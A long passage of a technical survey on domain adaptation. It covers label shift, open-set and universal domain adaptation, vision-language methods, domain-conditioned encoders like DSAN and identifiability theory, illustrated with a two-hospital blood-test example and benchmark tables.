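Class weights do not solve this problem. A weight applies to every patient in a class, tested or not, so the share of tested patients stays at 5%. Giving tested patients a weight of 20 and the others 0 would make the two hospitals alike, but those weights depend on inputs instead of labels. Even this fails if the source never runs the test, because it then has no tested patients to weight.

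Correcting the class proportions can raise the best achievable accuracy without recovering the target-specific feature. If 90% of target patients have the disease, a model adjusted for that proportion can reach 90% accuracy by predicting disease for everyone. Using the checklist does not improve on this, because even a patient with a negative checklist is more likely to be ill than healthy. The blood test would still give 95% accuracy.

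### Using a few target labels

A developer with some target labels can also require the label to have the same distribution given the features in both domains, p_S(Y | Z) = p_T(Y | Z). Invariant risk minimisation, which Wu and colleagues describe as a method for several labelled sources, is used to learn features on which the same linear predictor is best in every domain. The labelled target examples can serve as one more domain.

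This requirement gives a different result from class-wise matching on the blood test. An encoder that reverses the test fails, because a patient with Z = +1 has the disease with probability 0.80 in the source and 0.05 in the target. An encoder that keeps both s and u passes, because no combination of the two occurs at both hospitals, so the relation between the representation and the disease cannot conflict between them. With a linear predictor, the result also depends on the loss function. Under squared error, no single linear rule on s and u is best at both hospitals, so the encoder fails the linear version of the requirement. Under the log(1/q) loss that DANN uses for source labels, the encoder passes if the tests make their errors independently, because the sum of their log-odds, s · ln 4 + u · ln 19, is then best at both hospitals. Wu and colleagues also note evidence that invariant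 risk minimisation can find the wrong invariance, especially with nonlinear models.

The classifier has to learn what a positive test means from the target labels, because passing the requirement doesn't provide that information. For a single strong feature, a small number of labels can be enough. With 100 labelled target patients, the standard error of the blood test's measured accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points. The earlier calculation from agreement with the checklist needed 1,000 unlabelled patients for the same precision, and it was valid only if the two tests' errors were independent.

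## Classes that appear only in the target

Class weights correct the proportions of classes that both domains share, but they can't help with a class that has no source examples to weight. Such a private class could be a new product in a shop's photographs, or a cell type found in only one of two datasets. *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition* (2019) calls the problem open-set domain adaptation. In most later work, the target contains all the source classes plus some private ones, which the model should label "unknown".

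Suppose the source is half cats and half dogs, and the target is 35% cats, 35% dogs and 30% foxes. A classifier that can output "cat", "dog" or "unknown" makes no errors on the source, so it never outputs "unknown" there. If the source and target features have the same distribution, it never outputs "unknown" in the target either. It therefore labels every fox a cat or a dog, and its target accuracy is at most 70%. A classifier can detect all the foxes without making source errors only if the total variation distance between the two feature distributions is at least 0.3.

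This argument shows that matching misplaces the foxes, but it doesn't show that it erases them. An encoder could squeeze the target's cats into part of the region where the source's cats lie and put foxes in the rest, and a refitted classifier could still find them. That changes if the encoder also gives cats the same distribution in both domains, and dogs too. Let c, d and f be the feature distributions of cats, dogs and foxes. Then

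0.5c + 0.5d = 0.35c + 0.35d + 0.3f, which gives f = 0.5c + 0.5d.

The foxes now have the same feature distribution as an even mix of cats and dogs. At every feature value, 30% of the target inputs are foxes, so no classifier can use these features to pick them out. Perfectly matching both the known classes and the whole target to the source therefore removes the information that distinguishes the new class.

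### An output for unknown inputs

Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, let the encoder either align a target input with the source or reject it. Their classifier has one output for each known class and one for "unknown", and it also takes over the discriminator's role. If p is the probability it gives to "unknown", the adversarial loss for a target input is

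L_adv = −t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p),

with t = 0.5. The classifier minimises L_source + L_adv, so it tries to give every target input a p of 0.5. The encoder minimises L_source − L_adv through a gradient reversal layer, so it tries to move p away from 0.5. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.20 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so either direction works. An input that starts below 0.5 moves towards the known classes, and one that starts above 0.5 moves towards rejection. With t = 1 the loss is just −log p, the encoder can only lower p, and the method becomes ordinary matching.

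The threshold has an odd property. Where the source features have density s and the target features density q, a classifier that has fully adjusted to the current encoder outputs

p = t · q / (s + q).

This never exceeds t. Even in a region with no source examples, p is exactly 0.5, the borderline between known and unknown. It can rise well above 0.5 only because the encoder keeps changing before the classifier has caught up. In one experiment, after 500 passes through the data, many unknown images did have a high p and many known ones a low p. But this separation depends on how training proceeds, as CDAN's gains do.

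The direction an input moves depends on how much it resembles the source. In a test on VisDA-2017, the known classes were vehicles, and the unknown ones included people and horses. The model labelled some of the unknown images as motorcycles, probably because photographs of motorcycles often have people in them. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) also criticises the method for aligning unknown classes with known ones that look similar.

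### Scoring known and unknown classes together

Saito and colleagues also tested digits, with 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as unknown. The table gives averages over three pairs of datasets, in percent. The first three methods used a separate classifier, fitted after the features were learned, that rejected an input if no known class was probable enough.

| Method | Known classes | Unknown class | Average over the six classes | Harmonic mean |
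|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7 | 65.7 | 59.1 | 61 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 68.8 | 58.4 | 68.0 | 63 |
| DANN's matching | 69.4 | 15.3 | 60.4 | 25 |
| Saito and colleagues | 81.7 | 85.9 | 82.4 | 84 |

DANN's matching improved accuracy on the known digits by almost 12 points but cut detection of the unknown ones from 66% to 15%. The average over the six classes, then the usual measure, rose slightly, which hid the loss. This average gives "unknown" the same weight as each known class, even if half of the target is unknown. Bucci, Loghmani and Tommasi (2020) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation* that a model that is perfect on ten known classes and never rejects anything scores 90.9% on this measure.

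They proposed the harmonic mean instead, as did Fu, Cao and colleagues, in *Learning to Detect Open Classes for Universal Domain Adaptation*:

H = 2 · a · b / (a + b),

where a is the accuracy on known classes and b is the share of unknown inputs that the model rejects. (Bucci and colleagues average a over classes, Fu and colleagues over images. The last column above uses the averages in the table.) H is zero if either part is zero. It is now standard, and *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports it together with both parts.

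H does not depend on how common unknown inputs are, so a model can have a high H even when most of its rejections are wrong. A model that detects 90% of unknown inputs and wrongly rejects 10% of known ones, with no other errors, has an H of 90%. If 30% of target inputs are unknown, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 2% are unknown, 16% are correct.

### Leaving private classes out of the matching

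In *Universal Domain Adaptation*, You, Long and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that the target contains every source class. Either domain may have classes the other lacks, and the developer doesn't know which. Their method keeps DANN's discriminator but weights each example in its loss. A target example gets a high weight if the classifier predicts its class with high confidence and a second domain classifier scores it as similar to the source.

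Fu and colleagues kept this design and changed the weight. They trained several classifiers on the same features and used

w = [(1 − entropy) + (1 − disagreement) + confidence] / 3.

Confidence is the highest class probability, averaged over the classifiers. Disagreement is how much their predictions vary. Entropy and disagreement are rescaled to between 0 and 1. The three measures fail in different cases. With 100 classes, a prediction split evenly between two of them has only 15% of the maximum entropy, close to that of a certain prediction, but its confidence is just 0.5. Disagreement can help when one classifier is confidently wrong, because several classifiers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

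The discriminator's loss is then

L_disc = average over source of w_y · log(1/r) + average over target of w · log(1/r),

where r is the probability given to the correct domain. The source weight w_y is the average probability of class y among target examples whose w is above a threshold w₀, so source classes that seem to be missing from the target also count less. At test time, the model rejects any input with w at or below w₀.

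In the fox example, if the foxes get an average weight of 0.2 and the cats and dogs get 0.9, the foxes make up about 9% of the weighted target instead of 30%. Making fox features resemble source features then reduces the matching loss by much less.

On Office-31, H was 50.9% without adaptation, 50.6% with DANN, 63.5% with You et al.'s weights and 73.1% with Fu et al.'s. You et al.'s method had scored 89.2% on the old measure. Adding similarity to the source back into Fu et al.'s weights changed H by only 0.01 points.

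All of this assumes that a model is less certain about private classes because it has no labels for them, which *Universal Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation by Mitigating Common-Class Bias* (2024) describes as a common assumption. Matching can undermine this assumption. If the encoder moves some foxes towards the cats, the classifier becomes more confident about those foxes, their weights rise, and matching pulls them harder towards the cats.

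One way around this is to detect unknown inputs with features that the matching can't alter. *SoDa2* (2026), a method for satellite-style images with many colour bands, trains a second encoder on target data alone, because the matching might suppress target-specific information. It then compares the two encoders' features to detect unknown inputs.

Weighting individual examples would not preserve a feature like the blood test, because every target patient has a result and the weights would exclude all of those patients.

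### Separating first and choosing a threshold

According to *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026), recent open-set methods generally identify the private examples and then align the rest. Bucci and colleagues use image rotation to identify the private examples. They train a network on the source to predict both the class of an image and how far a second copy has been rotated. They count a target image as known if the network makes these predictions confidently. They then align the known images with the source and train the network to recognize the rejected ones as an extra class.

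The rotation-based method reached an H of 85.9% on Office-31, compared with 83.7% for Saito and colleagues' method. An earlier two-stage method reached only 72.5% in its better version, so having two stages is not enough. How well the method separated known from unknown images mattered more. A randomly chosen known image scored higher than a randomly chosen unknown one 91.5% of the time with rotation, and 79.9% of the time with the earlier method. Replacing the second stage's alignment with DANN's lowered H by only 0.8 points.

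*Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* objects to two-stage methods because errors from one stage carry over irreversibly into the next. *In defense of the two-stage framework for open-set domain adaptive semantic segmentation* (2026) defends the two-stage approach. Its first stage creates artificial unknown objects inside source images, so the network has reliable examples of what to reject before any adaptation begins.

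Every method still needs a cut-off. Bucci and colleagues use the average score over the target, which needs no tuning but marks some images as unknown even when there are no private classes. *OVANet* lists the thresholds used by You and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues as chosen by validation, which is a problem when the target has no labels. *OVANet* instead trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class, with source examples of the other classes as negatives, and marks an input as unknown if every classifier rejects it.

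A badly chosen threshold can ruin a method's results. When Bucci and colleagues ran You and colleagues' code on Office-Home with its published settings, it classified 75.2% of known images correctly but rejected almost none of the unknown ones, so H was 0.1%. Fu and colleagues reported an H of 56.6% for the same method, also on Office-Home. The two tests divided the classes differently, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

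The difficulty remains. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (2026) tunes each method on three to five separate domain pairs with labelled targets, and states that its protocol requires such pairs.

### Pretrained vision-language models

Much of the recent progress comes from models like CLIP, which were trained on image–text pairs from the web to give an image and its description similar vectors. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. *Target Semantics Clustering via Text Representations for Robust Universal Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses CLIP to find names for the classes that appear only in the target.

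Their method starts with a list of slots, 100 for most datasets. The first ones hold the source class names, and the rest hold random nouns from the dictionary WordNet. The search goes through the slots one by one, tries 300 other nouns in each of the random ones, and keeps the best or empties the slot. It can also drop source classes that the target seems to lack. The quantity it minimises is

(average entropy of the predictions) − 0.6 · (entropy of the average prediction),

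which is low when each image clearly fits one noun and the images are spread over many nouns. The method then fixes the nouns and fine-tunes CLIP on this loss and the source labels.

To decide whether to reject an image, it compares the image's similarity to the source classes with its similarity to the nouns that match none of them. It fits two bell curves to these scores, using the share of private classes found by the search, and derives the rejection threshold from the curves. On Office-Home, using that share raised H from 84.9% to 89.4%.

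The table shows H in percent when both domains have private classes. DomainNet is a larger collection with 345 categories.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, source only | ResNet-50, *OVANet* | CLIP, source only | CLIP, *OVANet* | CLIP, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 64.9 | 86.5 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Office-Home | 60.9 | 71.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 89.4 |
| DomainNet | 43.7 | 50.7 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 73.3 |
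| VisDA-2017 | 25.7 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 79.1 | 90.4 |

Switching *OVANet* from ResNet-50 to CLIP added 26 points on VisDA-2017, and the new method added another 11, but it was slightly worse than *OVANet* on Office-31. The new method's gains also came mostly from detecting target-only classes. Its better rejection score raised H from 82.9% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning on the target added 1.7 points.

*Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses BLIP, a model that generates text, to propose labels for target images without reference to the source classes.

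These scores probably overstate how well the methods would handle a truly new class. The "unknown" classes in these tests are absent from the source labels, but they are everyday objects such as household goods, and CLIP's pretraining data almost certainly included many of them with their names. The data would not include images or names for a newly discovered type of cell, or for a defect that only one factory's engineers have a word for.

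### Telling the new classes apart

Rejection gives all private classes the same label. In the digit experiment, a perfect model would label every 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 "unknown" and reach an H of 100%, even if its features mixed the five digits together.

Chang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Optimal Transport Framework for Universal Domain Adaptation*, therefore train the encoder to group target images as well. They use more cluster centres than the number of classes they expect, for example 150 for Office-Home, and assign images to similar centres while requiring every centre to get an equal share. Without this requirement, all the images could end up in one cluster. The encoder then learns to move each image's representation towards its assigned centre, and to give an image and its nearest neighbour the same assignment.

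To measure the result, they added a third part to the harmonic mean:

H³ = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/NMI).

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the true private classes and 1 if they match them exactly. H³ was 82.2% on Office-31 and 70.8% on Office-Home, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the next-best method.

H alone would have missed large differences. It was 88.5% from Amazon pictures to webcam images and 88.4% from DSLR photographs to Amazon pictures, but H³ was 85.3% for the first task and 71.5% for the second. These figures imply NMIs of about 0.80 and 0.52, respectively. Both NMI values are somewhat inflated because the evaluation gave the clustering algorithm the number of private classes.

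He et al. estimate the number of private classes in the target. When they varied the true number, the number of nouns that survived the search followed it. They merge the private classes into one for scoring, so their results don't show how pure the clusters are. *Recall and Refine* (2024) likewise gives its classifier several "unknown" outputs and merges them for evaluation.

Clusters can also become outdated if the target keeps changing. *GMM-COMET* (2026) tested methods on a series of targets and attributes one drop in performance to stored cluster centres that no longer fitted the data after each shift, particularly the centres of unknown classes.

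A cluster also has no meaning until someone inspects it. If all its examples belong to one class, labelling a single example is enough to name the whole cluster, which is a good use of a small labelling budget. If the cluster mixes two classes, that label will be wrong for some of its examples.

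## Telling the encoder which domain an input comes from

Most of the methods so far apply the same encoder to every input, whichever domain it comes from. This is a problem when the same input means different things in the two domains. One remedy is to give the encoder the domain as a second input, which is possible because the developer knows the domain of every example, including the target examples without labels.

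### Shared and domain-specific copies of each feature

Daumé proposed an early form of this idea, feature augmentation, in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2007) for problems with some labelled target data. Feature augmentation replaces each source input x with (x, x, 0) and each target input x with (x, 0, x), then trains an ordinary classifier on these longer inputs. The first copy is shared, the second is only for the source and the third is only for the target. With K domains, there are K + 1 copies.

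Suppose we want to label parts of speech, with the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and reviews of computer hardware as the target. "The" is a determiner in both, so the classifier can put its weight for "the" on the shared copy. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the newspaper and a noun in the reviews, so its weights should go on the domain-specific copies.

*Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) describes the same method in terms of weights. The source classifier has weights w_S = g + a_S and the target classifier has w_T = g + a_T, where g is shared. In Daumé's version, training penalises |g|² + |a_S|² + |a_T|². For any given w_S and w_T, the best choice of g reduces this to

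⅓ · (|w_S|² + |w_T|² + |w_S − w_T|²).

The last term makes it costly for the two classifiers to differ, so they differ only where the labels give enough reason.

A part-of-speech classifier trained on newspaper text had an error rate of 12.0% on biomedical abstracts, and one trained on a much smaller set of labelled abstracts had 4.2%. Feature augmentation reduced the error to 3.6%. It did poorly at dividing sentences into phrases when the targets were eight separate sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. The source classifier already beat the target classifier there, and Daumé suggests that the domains may have been too similar for separate copies of the features to help.

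Without target labels, the penalty alone determines w_T. The penalty is smallest at w_T = w_S/2, which gives the same yes-or-no decisions as the source classifier if the threshold is zero. In the two-hospital example, the blood test would get a weight of zero. Unsupervised adaptation therefore needs another signal to determine how the encoder should use the domain.

### When the same input has two meanings

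Stojanov and colleagues use feature matching as that signal. Their method, the domain-specific adversarial network (DSAN), assumes that the data arise in two steps. The label Y first produces the features Z, in the same way in both domains. Then Z and a domain parameter θ together produce the input X:

Y → Z → X ← θ.

In a photograph, Y could be the object, Z its outline and θ the lighting.

Recovering Z from X requires knowing θ. Suppose X = Z + θ, with θ = 0 in the source and θ = 3 in the target. An input of 4 then means Z = 4 in the source but Z = 1 in the target, and no function of X alone can return both answers. Z and θ are independent, but once X is known, each provides information about the other.

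Two propositions describe what goes wrong without the domain input. The first is the earlier result about inputs that occur in both domains with different probabilities. Suppose 30% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs lie in a region A. If the encoder keeps A separate from all other inputs, the features from A also make up 30% of the source features and 60% of the target features, so the two feature distributions cannot match. An encoder without the domain input can still match them by giving some inputs from A the same features as inputs outside A, but this may remove information about the label.

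The second proposition concerns a region where every input has a different label in the two domains. A fixed encoder and classifier give the same answer for an input in either domain, so whatever features the encoder uses, their source and target error rates within that region add up to at least 1.

Both problems mainly affect data with few dimensions, such as measurements in science and medicine. Night photographs usually differ from daytime ones in so many ways that an encoder can work out the domain from the image. It can also work out the domain in the two-hospital example, because u is 0 only in the source. In such cases the domain label gives the encoder no new information.

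### How DSAN limits what the domain can change

DSAN represents θ as a single number, a linear function of a domain index that is 0 for the source and 1 for the target. The network receives this number along with the input, which adds a domain-dependent constant to each hidden unit in the first layer. *Learning Domain-Invariant Subspace using Domain Features and Independence Maximization* (2016) describes the same effect in a linear encoder, where it lets the encoder treat inputs differently when they look similar but have different meanings. In a linear encoder, the constants can only shift a whole domain, but later layers in a neural network can turn them into more complicated changes. Adding this input to one encoder takes far fewer parameters than using two separate encoders.

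Training combines five losses.

1. **Classification.** The classifier predicts source labels from Z, as in DANN.
2. **Matching.** This is DANN's adversarial loss. For low-dimensional data, maximum mean discrepancy can replace it.
3. **Reconstruction.** A decoder receives Z and θ and reproduces X. The loss is the squared error over both domains.
4. **Entropy.** This loss is lower when the classifier is more confident about target examples, which discourages class boundaries that run through dense groups of target data.
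5. **Translation.** This loss limits how far θ can change the relation between inputs and labels.

The reconstruction loss alone does not make Z mean the same thing in both domains. Since the decoder receives θ, it could decode the same value of Z as a cat in the source domain and a dog in the target domain.

The translation loss is meant to prevent this. The network encodes a labelled source example and then decodes it with the target's θ. The result approximates how that example would have looked in the target, and it keeps the source label. An auxiliary classifier has to predict this label from either the ordinary reconstruction or the translated version, with no indication of which one it has received. If translation turned source cats into dogs, the classifier would receive similar images of dogs labelled "dog" in the reconstructions and "cat" in the translations. It could not fit both,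 so the loss would stay high.

Stojanov and colleagues derive this loss from the mutual information between θ and the pair (X, Y), which measures how much an input and its label together reveal about the domain. When the two domains are equally likely, this mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their joint distributions. An upper bound on the divergence has three parts. One depends only on the inputs, and the method treats it as fixed. The other two measure how badly a single auxiliary classifier predicts the labels in each domain, and the translation loss reduces them.

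### What the domain input achieved

For a simulated test, Stojanov and colleagues generated two equally common classes as round clouds of points with a standard deviation of 1. They shifted the source and rotated it by 45 degrees, and shifted the target in another direction. The clouds then have these centres:

| Domain | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1.4, −1.4) | (3.5, 0.7) |
| Target | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

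The class centres are 3 apart in each domain, so the best possible accuracy is 93.3%. But the target's class 1 lies closer to the source's class 0 than to the source's class 1, so the ideal source classifier would label almost the whole target as class 0 and get 53.3% right.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on this test and on three real datasets.

| Data | DANN | DSAN without the translation loss | DSAN |
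|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | 58.2 | 79.4 | 87.0 |
| Wi-Fi localisation | 32.6 | 31.5 | 37.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 76.3 | 78.9 | 80.7 |
| ImageCLEF photographs | 85.0 | 88.3 | 90.7 |

(The published table gives DANN's average on the Amazon reviews as 64.9%, but its twelve results average 76.3%. DSAN's lead is therefore 4.4 points, not 15.8.)

Domain Separation Networks, which use the domain for reconstruction but not for computing the shared features, scored 58.8% on the simulated points, about the same as DANN. DSAN without the translation loss scored 79.4%, so the domain input helped there.

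On the Wi-Fi data, the domain input did not help by itself. The task is to identify which of 19 parts of a hallway a device is in from the signals of 67 access points, and the three domains are recordings from different times. Stojanov and colleagues checked the data by hand and found both of the problems their propositions describe, so a domain input should matter most on data like this. Yet the version without the translation loss scored about a point lower than DANN. Adding the translation loss raised accuracy by 6.3 points, but the full method was still wrong more than 60% of the time.

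None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the domain input, because DSAN without the translation loss still has a decoder, which DANN lacks. On ImageCLEF, DSAN also used pseudo-labels. Stojanov and colleagues tested seven reduced versions of DSAN on that dataset, which scored between 87.8% and 89.6%, compared with 90.7% for the full method. The Amazon results for DSAN come from the best pass through the data, which a developer could not identify without target labels, while the Wi-Fi results come from the last pass.

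### Other ways to describe the domain

Many neural networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's average over a batch of examples and divide by its standard deviation. With domain-specific normalisation, each domain d has its own average m_d and standard deviation s_d, so a feature h becomes

(h − m_d) / s_d.

The formula can cancel the difference if one scanner makes every image brighter and increases the contrast. It gives the network much less freedom than DSAN's encoder has. Since s_d is positive, it cannot reverse the order of two target inputs on any feature.

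Normalisation can cause errors when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose a feature averages 0 for healthy patients and 1 for sick patients at both hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. Half of the source patients are sick, but 90% of the target patients are. Without normalisation, a threshold of 0.5 identifies 99.4% of sick patients at both hospitals. With normalisation, the threshold becomes 0, which corresponds to an original feature value of 0.9 at the target hospital. Sick patients there average only 0.1 above that value, so the classifier identifies 69% of them. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' corollary that separate encoders do not correct label shift.

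Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, used instance normalisation, a related step that needs no domain label. It rescales each image by the image's own average and standard deviation. For a network trained only on MNIST, it raised accuracy on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, from 27.9% to 40.9%. When they adapted a model from SVHN to MNIST, however, it lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 94.5%.

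A domain can also be a point on a scale, such as a patient's age. Separate labels for each age would not express that a 41-year-old is more like a 40-year-old than like an 80-year-old. *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses a continuous index instead, and compares two ways of making the features independent of it. The first keeps each feature's mean and variance the same at every value of the index. The second keeps the index's mean and variance the same for every combination of feature values. With 100 features that each take four values, and four values of the index, the first involves 800 means and variances. The second involves two for each of 4¹⁰⁰ combinations, so it is a much stronger requirement.

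Stojanov and colleagues point out that a continuous domain index, such as age, may help to predict the label, whereas DSAN assumes that the domain index does not. Many diseases, for example, become more common with age. If the features are independent of age, a classifier that receives only the features will predict the disease equally often at every age. To do better, it would need age as a separate input.

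Neither kind of index helps much with a new hospital whose number is arbitrary. A more general solution is to give the model unlabelled examples from the domain as context. Stojanov and colleagues mention an early version by Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in which a kernel classifier takes both an input and the distribution of inputs in its domain.

A set of examples can reveal more than a single one, as the blood test shows. Suppose a developer has labelled data from many hospitals that run the test, but some hospitals record a positive result as +1 and others as −1. One patient's record does not show which convention the hospital uses. Across many patients, the recorded result agrees with the checklist 77% of the time under the first convention and 23% under the second. Going by the majority of 25 unlabelled patients would give the wrong convention less than 0.2% of the time. A network that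 receives such a set could learn this rule from the labelled hospitals and apply it to a new one. It could not learn the rule if none of the labelled hospitals ran the test.

### When several domains determine the hidden causes

With several domains, it is sometimes possible to prove that unlabelled data determine which parts of the input the domain changes. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, assume that hidden variables produce each input:

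x = g(c, s), with s = f_d(s̃).

The distribution of c is the same in all domains, while that of s changes. The variable s̃ is the shared version of s, before the function f_d adapts it to domain d. The label depends on c and s̃, so this model, unlike a method that keeps only invariant features, can use the changing part for prediction once it has undone the effect of the domain.

Each f_d acts on one component of s at a time and preserves its order. If a brightness component is uniform between 0 and 10 in the source and between 50 and 70 in the target, a source value of 9 corresponds to a target value of 68, because both are brighter than 90% of their domain. The model can therefore align the two domains by rank without target labels. It also requires equal class proportions, because the ranks would be misaligned if the target had more examples of a bright class.

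The proofs need several further assumptions:

- The function g is smooth, invertible and the same in every domain.
- Within each domain, the hidden variables are independent and every combination of their values is possible.
- The changing components vary enough between domains. For k changing components, the theorem requires 2k + 1 domains whose distributions differ in sufficiently independent ways.
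- Any set of hidden values that has the same probability in every domain must be defined by c alone.

Under these assumptions, a model with this structure that reproduces the distribution of inputs in every domain also recovers the hidden variables. It recovers each changing component separately, up to the order of the components and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. It recovers the invariant components only as a group, so they may be mixed with one another but not with the changing ones. A classifier trained on the recovered c and s̃ with source labels is therefore also correct for the target.

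These theorems require every combination of values to be possible in every domain, so they don't apply to the blood test, where u is always 0 in the source. They cover information that takes different forms in different domains, but not information missing from the source.

Kong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with two invariant and two changing components, a setup for which the theory requires five domains. They measured recovery of the changing components by a correlation and recovery of the invariant group by the share of variance explained, with 1 being perfect on both. The scores for the changing and invariant components were, respectively, 0.67 and 0.59 with three domains, 0.80 and 0.74 with five, and 0.91 and 0.85 with nine.

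For real images, they built an autoencoder with a separate function f_d for each domain. They tested it on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using each style in turn as the target and the other three as sources. The method reached 93.5% on PACS, compared with 81.5% for DANN and 91.3% for the best earlier method. On Office-Home it reached 76.2%, compared with 69.4% for DANN.

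Most of this gain did not come from the part of the method that the theory covers, as the average accuracies in percent show:

| Losses used | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 82.1 | 67.2 |
| Source labels and entropy of target predictions | 92.0 | 75.8 |
| All, including the autoencoder | 93.5 | 76.2 |

The autoencoder's losses added only 1.5 and 0.4 points. The experiments also do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the main versions used four changing components, which would require nine domains, and PACS and Office-Home each have four.

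### Allowing the label's causes and effects to change

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumptions that the hidden variables are independent and that class proportions stay the same. It divides the variables that help predict the label into three groups. Parents influence the label, children are influenced by it, and spouses are other causes of the children. If the label is a lung disease, smoking could be a parent, coughing could be a child, and air pollution could be a spouse because it also causes coughing.

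Recovering these variables as a single group is not enough, because their relation to the label may differ in the target. Recovering the three groups separately allows the model to break the prediction into simpler parts. For class k,

P(Y = k | X) is proportional to P(children | Y = k, spouses) · P(Y = k | parents).

The paper's first theorem shows that the combined group can be recovered, and the second shows that it can be separated into three. Both require enough variation between domains. With n hidden variables, they need at least 2n + 1 domains (nine for four variables), plus more for links between variables.

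The third theorem shows that unlabelled target data can then determine both parts of the formula. It assumes that only a few parameters of the children's distribution differ between domains, and that there are enough source domains to learn how they vary. It also needs a linear independence condition, which Ng and colleagues call rather mild, but which rules out the main danger, that one class in one possible domain has the same distribution as a different class in another. The condition would fail, for example, if the domains could include hospitals where a positive blood test means disease and others where it means health, because the test results of sick patients in one would look exactly like those of healthy patients in the other.

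The method reached 77.3% on Office-Home and 93.7% on PACS, 1.1 and 0.2 points above Kong and colleagues' method. Without any of its autoencoder losses, it reached 75.9% on Office-Home. The improvement is small, and again the benchmarks have too few domains to test the theory.

*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) needs only one source but makes a more restrictive assumption. The developer must know the label's parents, children and spouses, and the probability of the label given these variables must be the same in both domains. In a simulated example, another set of variables was strongly related to the label, but the relation changed sign in the target. A model restricted to the stable variables explained 82% of the variance in the target, while a model that used all the variables had an error almost ten times as large. This approach avoids misleading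 features, but it does not help with the blood test, which is missing from the source.

### Whether an encoder can align anything with anything

A match between the two domains' features proves less when the encoder is freer to treat the domains differently. Shu and colleagues objected to DANN on these grounds: if no input can occur in both domains and the encoder can compute any function, it can map target inputs to features in any way that reproduces the source's feature distribution. Giving the encoder the domain label makes this possible even when the inputs overlap, because the same pair of input and label can never occur in both domains.

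As in the earlier counterexamples, a discriminator cannot detect such a rearrangement. *DimFlow* (2026), a paper on reconstructing moving 3D scenes, makes the same point about features assigned to the wrong places in a scene. With ten equally common digits, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair the target's classes with the source's, and only one is correct. In Kong and colleagues' example, the domains contain digits at different angles, and an unrestricted model could match 1s with 9s.

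Shu and colleagues tested the effect of encoder capacity by attaching DANN's discriminator to different layers of a network that adapted from MNIST to SVHN. Attaching it to a later layer makes more of the network act as the encoder. The table includes a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains' features, and this divergence can be at most about 0.69.

| Layers before the output | Divergence, at least | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
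|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.644 | 99.0% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 0.486 | 99.2% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 0.235 | 99.3% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 97.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 0.036 | 94.8% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 98.6% | 35.0% |

Training was unstable at the two layers left out. With a larger encoder, the features appeared almost perfectly matched and source accuracy stayed high, but target accuracy fell to about 35%. The divergences are only lower bounds, so a stronger discriminator might have found more differences.

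One reply is to assume that examples in the same dense group belong to the same class (the cluster assumption). Shu and colleagues added the entropy loss that DSAN later used, along with a penalty when small changes to an input altered the prediction. At four layers before the output, this raised target accuracy from 40.0% to 61.5%. In the best configurations, it raised DANN's accuracy from 60.6% to 73.3%, and a second stage of training on the target data alone raised it to 76.5%. They tuned each task with 1,000 labelled target examples, so these results are not fully unsupervised.

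A loss based on the cluster assumption penalizes the classifier for splitting a group between classes, but not for giving the whole group the wrong label. If an encoder places all the target domain's 1s where the source domain's 9s lie, the classifier can confidently label every one of them a 9.

DSAN limits the effect of the domain, but this limit is weak when the input already reveals the domain. The mutual information between the domain and the pair (X, Y) is then at its maximum of 1 bit, however the labels are arranged. In the two-hospital example, suppose the encoder outputs s in the source and either u or −u in the target. The auxiliary classifier can recognise translated records because u is not 0 in them, and it can learn either meaning of the test for those records. The translation loss is therefore the same for the correct encoder and the reversed one.

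Stojanov and colleagues argue that their constraint should still help when the inputs do not overlap, and the 2.4-point gain on ImageCLEF supports this. Training may explain the gain. Real auxiliary classifiers have limited capacity, and an encoder that shares nearly all of its weights between the domains may learn small adjustments more easily than large ones.

The simulated points are consistent with this. Swapping the target's two classes would have matched the features equally well, and the translation loss would hardly have prevented it. The closest two clouds with different labels are 2.0 apart under the correct alignment and 2.1 apart under the swapped one, so the auxiliary classifier's task is about equally hard in both cases. But the correct alignment moves the target's centres by a mean squared distance of 8.8, compared with 15.1 for the swap. DSAN reached 87% accuracy, so training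 generally found the correct alignment. The same tendency could be harmful in a problem where the wrong alignment required the smaller change.

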